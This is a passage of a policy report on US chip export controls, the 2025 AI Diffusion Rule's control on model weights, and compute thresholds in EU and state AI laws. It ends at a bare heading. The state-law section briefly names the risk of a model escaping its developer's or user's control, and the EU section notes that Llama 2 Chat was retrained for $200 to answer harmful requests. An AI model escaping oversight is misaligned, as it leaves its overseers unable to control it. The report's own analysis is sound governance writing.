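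A designer can get under the density limit by spreading less processing power over more silicon. Nvidia did roughly this with the H20, its next chip for China. The H20 uses the same large, 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

BIS had also created a lower category for weaker data-center chips. It has two branches:

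- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The H20 falls outside the first branch because its TPP is 32 points too low, and outside the second because its density is below 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed it to fit under the limits.

| Chip | Main link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Caught by the 2022 test? | Caught by the 2023 test? |
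|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No, links too slow | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No, links too slow | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No, processor too slow | No |

The 2023 test restricted training much more effectively. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak processing speed of one H800. But BIS did not limit memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory at about 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100. An H20 can therefore generate text for a single user faster than an H100, even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

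An exception called Notified Advanced Computing let sellers ship chips in the lower category to China if they notified BIS first and officials raised no objection within 25 days. BIS explained that these chips were less powerful, but that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems on them. The exception also covered the fastest gaming cards. The first test had not restricted Nvidia's RTX 4090 because the card has no fast links, but its TPP of about 5,285 exceeded the second test's limit. Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China.

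In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to fit just under a limit and it still enabled AI, she would control it the next day. The H20 was not controlled until April 2025, under the next administration. With a fixed numerical limit, companies know what they can sell, but they can also design chips to fall just under it. BIS can change the limit, but by then buyers may already have large numbers of the chips designed to fit the old one.

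### Supercomputers, factories and foreign subsidiaries

Both chip tests apply to one chip at a time. A buyer could assemble thousands of permitted chips into a very powerful machine, so in 2022 BIS also restricted sales by what the buyer was building. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, inside 41,600 cubic feet, which is about the size of a room 65 feet square and 10 feet high. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. Anyone who knew that chips or computers were going into such a machine in China needed a license, even for types that were otherwise free of controls.

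This rule later affected the H20. In April 2025 Nvidia told its investors that the government now required a license for the chip because of the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 can perform about 44 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, so roughly 4,550 of them would reach the rule's threshold of 200 petaflops and easily fit in the space it specifies.

The supercomputer rule depends heavily on what sellers know. A commenter pointed out that the owner of a smaller computer could quietly upgrade it past the limit, which would force exporters to question every customer. BIS replied that it expected sellers to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it would keep adding supercomputer sites to the Entity List. It also confirmed that distant computers working together over the internet do not count as one supercomputer.

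The 2022 rule also addressed a gap in controls on parts made abroad. BIS explained that many supercomputer components use American technology but come from factories in other countries, where ordinary export controls would not cover them. It therefore extended the foreign direct product rule to supercomputers in China and, more broadly, to 28 organizations on the Entity List.

China could also respond to the loss of foreign chips by making its own. The 2022 rule put certain chipmaking machines on the control list. It also required sellers to get a license to supply anything under US jurisdiction, even ordinary items, to factories in China that make advanced memory chips or processors labeled 16 or 14 nanometers or smaller. Without this requirement, a factory might have replaced a listed machine with several unlisted ones.

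Foreign machines could still have filled the gap, especially if American engineers installed and repaired them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore required Americans to get a license before they shipped, serviced or helped supply such equipment for an advanced Chinese factory, even if none of the equipment was American. BIS would review applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies, and would review the rest with a presumption of denial. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the equipment controls.

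By then BIS had also learned of Chinese companies that, according to press reports, bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and used them in data centers outside China. The original rule had applied to exports to China, so a Chinese cloud company could set up a data center in another country and keep training AI models there. The 2023 rule closed this gap by basing the restriction on where a company had its headquarters instead of where the chips were shipped. BIS also extended the license requirement for AI chips to about 40 countries to make diversion through third countries harder.

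Neither change clearly covered a Chinese company that rented chips from a foreign owner, although a later reading of the headquarters rule would cover some rentals. After the first rule, a commenter had warned about rentals. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies for ideas about further regulation.

### Objections from Beijing and from industry

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and said the measures would hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones. In December 2022 Beijing filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. American officials answered that the organization was not the place to settle national security questions.

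Some American commenters also worried that the controls contradicted Washington's support for free trade and would provoke retaliation. BIS denied that it had acted to protect American business and repeated its concerns about Chinese weapons. It said it had considered the possible consequences but could not let them deter it. By then, China had begun requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

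The dispute over motives is hard to settle from the texts. BIS gave military and human rights reasons throughout, and Raimondo said in 2023 that the aim was not to hurt China's economy. But Sullivan had described computing as a source of economic growth as well as military power, and he wanted the largest possible lead in chips. Even if officials were thinking only of weapons, a rule that keeps the best chips from all Chinese companies also holds back those with no connection to weapons.

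The public sent BIS 43 relevant comments on the first rule. One of the most direct challenged the military case, arguing that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China and that China could probably develop more advanced ones for AI, though slowly and at great cost. BIS accepted that some weapons may not need the best chips but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. It did not respond to the point that China could develop its own advanced chips. That point weakens the case for the controls less than it seems to, because Buchanan says they were meant to make China's progress slower and more expensive.

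Companies also warned that the controls could weaken the industry they were supposed to protect. Chipmakers often spend their Chinese revenue on research in the United States, and foreign manufacturers might stop using American parts and tools to escape US jurisdiction. BIS agreed that trade with China was important but argued that military-civil fusion left it little choice. It declined to narrow the foreign direct product rules, though it promised to watch for signs that manufacturers were replacing American technology.

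Another objection was that the United States was acting alone. One commenter quoted Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead and argued that Washington would struggle to do so if it alienated allies and trading partners. BIS said it would submit the new controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods. Agreement there was unlikely because the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Japan and the Netherlands did restrict their own exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, which partly answered the objection.

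The revisions did not satisfy the chip companies. In October 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said that overly broad, unilateral controls could harm the industry without making anyone safer, because foreign customers would look elsewhere. BIS had already acknowledged that the first rule might open a market for Chinese suppliers, and it asked the public for specific information about what those suppliers could make.

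## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its exemption for weaker models

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 applied mainly to China and a few dozen other countries. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to the whole world through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also created the first US export control on model weights.

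The rule's control on model weights covered only large closed-weight models, and it exempted those that BIS considered weaker than the best open-weight model. The control would therefore cover fewer closed models as open ones improved. BIS gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule.

### What BIS thought it could withhold

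In the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, BIS compared chips with know-how, which it had not done when explaining the earlier controls. It wrote that the designs of AI models and their supporting code are often public, and that others can reverse engineer the secret ones, which may be much easier than training new weights. A rival who obtained the design and code would still need the weights, and could not train its own without thousands of advanced chips. BIS therefore chose to control chips and closed weights.

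This is close to the weaker version of the case for compute, in which chips are a good point of control but not the only one. BIS assessed that developers of the most advanced closed models guarded the weights closely, so those weights could still be protected. But it found that companies around the world already stored models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that foreign developers offered comparable ones, so "imposing controls on such models would be ineffective".

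BIS had justified its earlier chip controls by arguing that even a small number of advanced chips could help China's armed forces. It was now also worried that thieves or smugglers might pass on chips from large clusters in other countries, or the models trained on them.

### Three groups of countries

The rule divided foreign buyers into three groups, mainly by where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. The most favored group was companies from 18 places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could generally buy advanced chips for use in those places without a license, but they had to promise not to pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere, or rent them to such companies for training models large enough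 to fall under the weights control.

For Country Group D:5 and Macau, BIS kept the presumption of denial. Every other country, including Poland, Israel, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, fell into a middle group with limits on quantity. BIS set the limits by adding up the TPP of all the chips, shown here with approximate equivalents in H100s:

| Way for a buyer in the middle group to get chips | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
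|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licenses, if the government gave Washington security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 99,800 |
| Approved data center operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

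Under the low-volume exception, a university or ordinary business could buy chips without a license if it certified that it was within the annual limit and the seller informed BIS. A year's limit of 1,700 H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak, would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, so no single buyer could train a frontier model this way.

BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward a country's cap, so small orders under the exception would not have counted. Thirty unrelated buyers, each ordering the maximum, could have imported more chips in one year than the country's ordinary cap allowed in three. This made the exception attractive for smuggling through front companies, although BIS treated companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer.

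The country cap was less strict than it sounds. A single cluster of all 49,900 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS expected the frontier to have advanced by 2027, and said the allocation would let buyers develop any model below that frontier. It set the allowances for approved operators about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Companies from the United States and the favored places could apply for a separate approval to build data centers almost anywhere. Approved companies could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the favored places, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

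These terms steered foreign customers toward data centers owned by American and allied companies, which was part of their purpose. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

### The first control on model weights

BIS added item 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, under the heading "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Parameters are the model's weights. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, as several AI laws do, and said it would consider better measures when they became available.

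The count included later training as well as the main run. BIS also anticipated distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train that model. Suppose a company used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large closed model, then 4 × 10^25 to train a smaller one mostly on the large model's unpublished outputs. The smaller model would count as at least 3.4 × 10^26, so the company could not avoid the control by exporting a distilled version.

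An exporter needed a license to send controlled weights to any country. A license exception let companies from the United States and the favored places keep the weights in data centers outside Group D:5 and Macau if they followed certain security measures. BIS would presumptively deny licenses for companies from anywhere else. It explained that even one diversion could spread the weights around the world, because anyone who obtained them could copy them and send them on.

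The control also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips under US jurisdiction. BIS did this by adapting the foreign direct product rule, treating the chips as a major component of the "plant" that makes the weights. For example, an Indian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed a US license to move its weights to a data center in Brazil.

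BIS placed no new restrictions on chatbots and similar services, so a customer in a country that could not receive a model's weights could still use the model over the internet.

### The exemptions for open and weaker models

BIS did not control published weights of any size. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less compute and closed developers had better methods that they kept secret.

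BIS also concluded that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It pointed to translation programs that small companies had built on open models, and noted that independent researchers could study open models for dangers. It also cited a July 2024 report in which NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, argued that open models bring less wealthy groups into AI research and reduce a few large developers' control of the market.

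A second exemption covered closed models that BIS described in the preamble as "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", as determined by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The exemption applied even to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS wanted to reduce the rule's burden on closed developers, and reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a more powerful one for free.

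The list entry contains a different test. It exempts a model trained with "fewer 'operations' than the number needed" to match the most advanced published model. The entry measures capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard sets of test questions and tasks, and assumes that the developer uses "the most efficient 'published' methods". If C is the compute used to train a closed model, and N is the number needed to match the best open one, then the closed model fell under the control only if

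C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ N

BIS added that N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that a model that had qualified for the exemption would not lose it when researchers found a way to train models with less compute. N could therefore rise but not fall. A company could work out whether its model was exempt, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or it could ask BIS to classify the model.

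The two descriptions agree only if closed and open developers get about the same capability from the same compute, and BIS thought closed developers got more. Under the list entry, a closed model could outperform every open one and still qualify for the exemption if its developer had trained it with less compute than the published methods would need, while an inefficiently trained model could need a license despite being worse than the best open one. The list entry is the binding text, so a developer that relied on the preamble could have misjudged whether its model was exempt.

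BIS set a separate threshold for closed models built on open ones, as when a company downloads an open model, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private. Under the list entry, the new weights needed no license unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of N, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry's figure is probably the intended one, since it is exactly a quarter of 10^26.

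For example, a company could start from an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but the company could export the weights without a license because its own addition was small enough. If it added 3 × 10^25 and N was no higher than 10^26, it would need a license. The allowance would grow with N once N passed 10^26.

### How one open release could free closed models

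Suppose that on a Monday, matching the best open model takes 9 × 10^25 operations, so the control starts at 10^26. Three American companies have closed models above that level. On Tuesday a foreign developer publishes the weights of a much better model, and government experts estimate that matching it with the best published methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Closed model | Training operations | License needed on Monday? | License needed on Wednesday? |
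|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| B | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| C | 6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

On Wednesday the owners of models A and B can send the weights almost anywhere without a license under 4E091. Other export rules, such as those on military buyers, might still block particular deals. The allowance for closed models built on open ones triples from 2.5 × 10^25 operations to 7.5 × 10^25. If someone publishes a training method in June that halves the necessary compute, N stays at 3 × 10^26 and models A and B stay exempt.

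The compute that the foreign developer actually used does not enter the calculation. If it trained its model with only 8 × 10^25 operations using unpublished methods, N would still be 3 × 10^26, because the published methods would need that many. If the developer had published its methods before the weights, matching the new model would take only 8 × 10^25 operations. N would then stay at Monday's 9 × 10^25, since it could not fall, and all three closed models would still need licenses. If the developer published its methods a month after the weights, N would already have risen to 3 × 10^26 and would not come back down. Read literally, the list entry made control of American models depend partly on whether a foreign company published its methods before or after its weights.

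The chip controls contain no similar test. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 falls into the top category however good open models become, and would even if a Chinese manufacturer sold an equally fast chip. BIS has to decide to loosen the chip rules, as it did for the H200 in January 2026, whereas the Diffusion Rule's control on weights would have loosened automatically.

Chip controls were also supposed to slow that process. Training an open model good enough to move the limit takes a large cluster, and BIS was trying to keep large clusters out of the countries it worried about. It had much less influence over developers in the United States and the favored places, who could buy the chips and publish any model they trained.

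### For and against the exemption

The argument for the exemption is that restricting exports of a closed model protects nobody if anyone can download an open model that is at least as capable. The restriction only burdens the closed model's developer, which has to apply for licenses while the open developer gives its model away. BIS also had to consider the 2018 export control act, which directs it to focus on core technologies that could pose a serious threat.

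A single foreign release of model weights could determine which American models the rule controlled. A Chinese company needs no permission from BIS to publish weights, and BIS cannot get them back once they are published. Even the extended foreign direct product rule would not have prevented this, because it covered closed models trained abroad on American chips but not published weights. A developer that had smuggled or rented those chips could therefore have exempted weaker American models from control by publishing its own model's weights.

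This objection is less damaging to the exemption than it first appears, because the harm comes from the foreign release, which gives everyone the new model. Keeping models A and B under license on Wednesday would not undo that. The objection does show how weak the control on weights was. American developers could also publish models of any size, so a company that could not get a license to send weights to one customer could have legally posted them online for anyone to download. BIS said it would keep monitoring open models and might act if the risks grew.

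A more specific flaw was the exemption's use of average benchmark scores. A new open model might match a closed model's average because it wrote excellent code, even if the closed model was far better at the biology that could help someone make a weapon. Releasing the open model would not give anyone those biological abilities, but it could exempt the closed model from the controls. The reasoning that nobody steals what they can download holds only if the open model is at least as good at the dangerous tasks, which BIS could have tested separately.

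### The positions of companies and allies

Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that the rule would ensure "the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world". Most public argument was about the chip limits. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reported that several prominent American technology companies thought the rule would hold back American business without solving the security problem, while other AI companies supported it.

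Nvidia was among the rule's strongest critics. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it came out, arguing that it would weaken America's competitive position and restrict technology already widely available in ordinary computers. Microsoft accepted the security standards for data centers but asked the new administration to drop the limits on quantity. Its president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group might turn to Chinese suppliers.

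Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the rule in comments to the Commerce Department in April 2025. It wanted BIS to tighten the 1,700-H100 exception for small orders, which smugglers could use, and to spend more on enforcement. It also suggested letting middle-group countries with secure data centers buy more chips through agreements between governments. Nvidia and Anthropic both had commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips abroad, while Anthropic needs large numbers of them and competes with foreign developers.

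The division of countries drew objections from allies. Only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union were in the favored group, even though companies and goods move freely among all of them. Poland, Portugal and Greece were left out despite being American allies in NATO, and Poland's government objected. Two European commissioners, Maroš Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy advanced chips without limits.

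The allies had a reasonable complaint, but being an ally was not enough to qualify. BIS said it had picked places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in the common interest. It did not publish a score for each country, so a government outside the group could not easily tell what it lacked.

### Non-enforcement and rescission

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who by then headed BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The earlier chip controls on China and other countries remained in force.

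The department's stated reasons for rescinding the rule were mostly about business and diplomacy. It said in guidance quoted in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds that BIS objected to giving trading partners "second-tier" status. These objections concern the country groups and the paperwork, not the reasoning about chips and weights.

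The timing probably mattered too. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) noted that President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, while American executives sought to expand their AI investments there. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where companies were planning very large data centers, were in the middle group. WilmerHale judged that the new administration kept the rule's aim of denying adversaries critical American AI technology.

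News reports called this a rescission, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations, still contained the exception for companies that wanted to store controlled weights abroad. A company that read only the regulations would have thought it needed a license that officials had said they would not require.

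BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on remote access to chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates the rescission to November 19 and says it removed the worldwide licensing framework. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half what the old low-volume exception allowed.

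BIS almost certainly rescinded the control on model weights as well. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS rescinded the regulations implementing the Diffusion Rule, which included the weights control, 4E091. This made little practical difference to developers, because BIS had never enforced the license requirement for weights.

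## Compute thresholds in AI law

The Diffusion Rule's control on weights began at 10^26 training operations. Several laws use a similar figure for the milder purpose of deciding which developers must report on their models, test them or publish safety plans.

A law could instead select models by what they can do, but developers can't be sure of a model's abilities until they have trained and tested it, whereas they can estimate its training compute in advance. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on 17 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the European Union's threshold, and its developer could work this out before renting any chips.

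The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, whereas nobody can draw up a precise list of the abilities that should count. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, though the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

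### The revoked US order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a powerful general model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. The reports had to describe the training, how the company protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

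The order also required the owners of very large clusters to report them. The threshold for reporting was a peak of 10^20 operations a second in one data center with fast links, which is the peak of about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. At 40 percent of its peak, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

### The European Union's presumption of risk

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission normally places a model in this category if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. It makes exceptions for narrow models, such as one that can only play chess or forecast the weather, even if training took 10^24 operations.

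Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the systemic-risk duties still apply to them.

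The developer of a model above the 10^25 threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to exceed 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2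 August deadline* explains that a company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

Very few modifications are that large. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the main training run. The rule therefore does not cover almost all of the people who adapt a model, including those who retrain it to answer harmful requests. The researchers who did this to Llama 2 Chat for $200 would have been far below the one-third threshold.

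### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law whose main threshold is 10^26 operations. The laws define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than that amount, including fine-tuning and other later training. All three define "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

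All three add a revenue test. A developer that crosses the compute threshold must publish basic information about each frontier model on release, such as its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments for each new model, and report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally.

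California's SB 53 came first. Its compute test applies to anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). A company can therefore be a frontier developer before its model is finished.

New York originally wrote a stricter law. The first version of its RAISE Act defined a large developer by total compute spending, with a threshold of $100 million, and explicitly covered some models made by distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes an amendment that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer mentions distillation.

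Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly outside audit of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with secrets removed, within 30 days of receiving it.

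| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for safety plans and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
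| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The revenue test spares startups, but a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet would also have only the basic duties. Revenue counts only for developers that have passed the compute test, so a very large company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under these laws.

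### What these laws need from the argument about chips

Compute thresholds depend on the second premise, that advanced capability takes large amounts of compute, but not on the third, that governments can withhold chips. If the US government lifted every chip control, SB 53 would still apply to the same developers.

The spread of know-how still limits what these laws can do. The duties fall on the developer, mostly around the time of release. Once the weights are public, someone who downloads and slightly modifies them usually has no duties. The EU's rules do apply to companies outside Europe that offer a model there, even as a free download, so a Chinese company publishing an open-weight model above 10^25 would normally owe the same duties as an American one. But if that company had no business in Europe, the Commission might find it hard to collect a fine.

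### A fixed threshold and improving methods

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and that methods improve by a factor of g each year. After t years the same ability takes

10^26 ÷ g^t

and falls to 10^25 when g^t = 10, or t = log 10 ÷ log g. Estimates of g vary widely. If g is 3, the ability falls below the EU's threshold after about 2.1 years, and if g is 6, after about 1.3 years.

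| Years from now | Compute needed if g = 3 | Compute needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The state laws would stop covering new models with this ability almost immediately, because their threshold is 10^26 itself.

How serious this is depends on the law's purpose. California's legislature wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a high threshold does that. Large developers usually reach a new ability first, so their tests and incident reports can warn everyone else before it becomes cheap. In the example, everyone else has between one and two years before the ability costs a tenth as much. The legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic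 risks and need further legislation.

As training budgets grow, more models cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. It warns that regulators may not be able to keep up and that the rules could burden too many developers.

The usual answer to these two problems is to update the threshold, but they call for opposite changes. A legislator worried about a particular ability would lower the threshold as methods improve, while one worried about paperwork, or interested only in the frontier, would raise it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and hardware. The version of the law dated July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold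 at 10^25. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state law's definitions every year from January 2027. It must keep the definitions aimed at the frontier, so it is more likely to propose raising the threshold than lowering it.

Another option is to count "effective compute", which is the actual number of operations multiplied by the improvement in methods since some starting date. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations two years after that date would count as 3.6 × 10^26 and still exceed a threshold of 10^26. But regulators would have to estimate the improvement, and companies keep many of their best methods secret. The measure would therefore lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

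### Distillation and inference

Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and another 5 × 10^24 on training a small one on its outputs. The small model's own training compute is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and the state laws' threshold of 10^26. The EU guidelines add the large model's compute to the small model's total, which puts it over the EU threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The state laws count later training of an existing model but have no provision for a new model trained on another's outputs, so the small model would probably fall outside them.

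The EU's method is harder to apply when a company distills a competitor's model through the competitor's public chatbot. The company knows how much compute it used, but the competitor may never have published its own figure.

A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation at inference, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning first or by producing many answers and picking the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that operators could use this to make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". However, the paper notes that the gains from extra inference tend to level off unless researchers put considerable work into extending them, so someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it.

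The state laws explicitly include reinforcement learning in the compute total. Developers commonly use this method, in which the training program rewards successful attempts, to teach models to reason at length. The total excludes the compute that the finished model uses on each problem.

Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not help much. If a 100-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it uses about 2 × 10^17 operations, a fifty-millionth of the EU's threshold. Adding up all of its users' requests would mostly measure how popular the model is. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also points out that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. It tentatively suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a second, lower one. The second threshold would amount to lowering the first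 unless it applied only to models run with unusually large amounts of inference, and to apply it that way the regulator would have to examine how people use each model.

### Dangers that compute predicts poorly

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the broadest case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

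Her objection is stronger for particular dangers than for general ability. Two companies could each use 2 × 10^26 operations to train models of the same size, with one company first removing most of the advanced biology from its training data. The models might be about equally good at writing code but differ greatly in how much they could help someone make a pathogen, and a compute threshold would not distinguish between them.

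Compute thresholds work even less well for specialized models. Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold for biology models, but AlphaFold 2, at fewer than 10^23 operations, would still have fallen below it. Current laws have no such threshold and apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a model that only designs proteins, however much compute it took to train. A law could set a separate threshold for each field, but legislators would need to know in advance which kinds of model are dangerous and how much compute they take.

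### The threshold as a first filter

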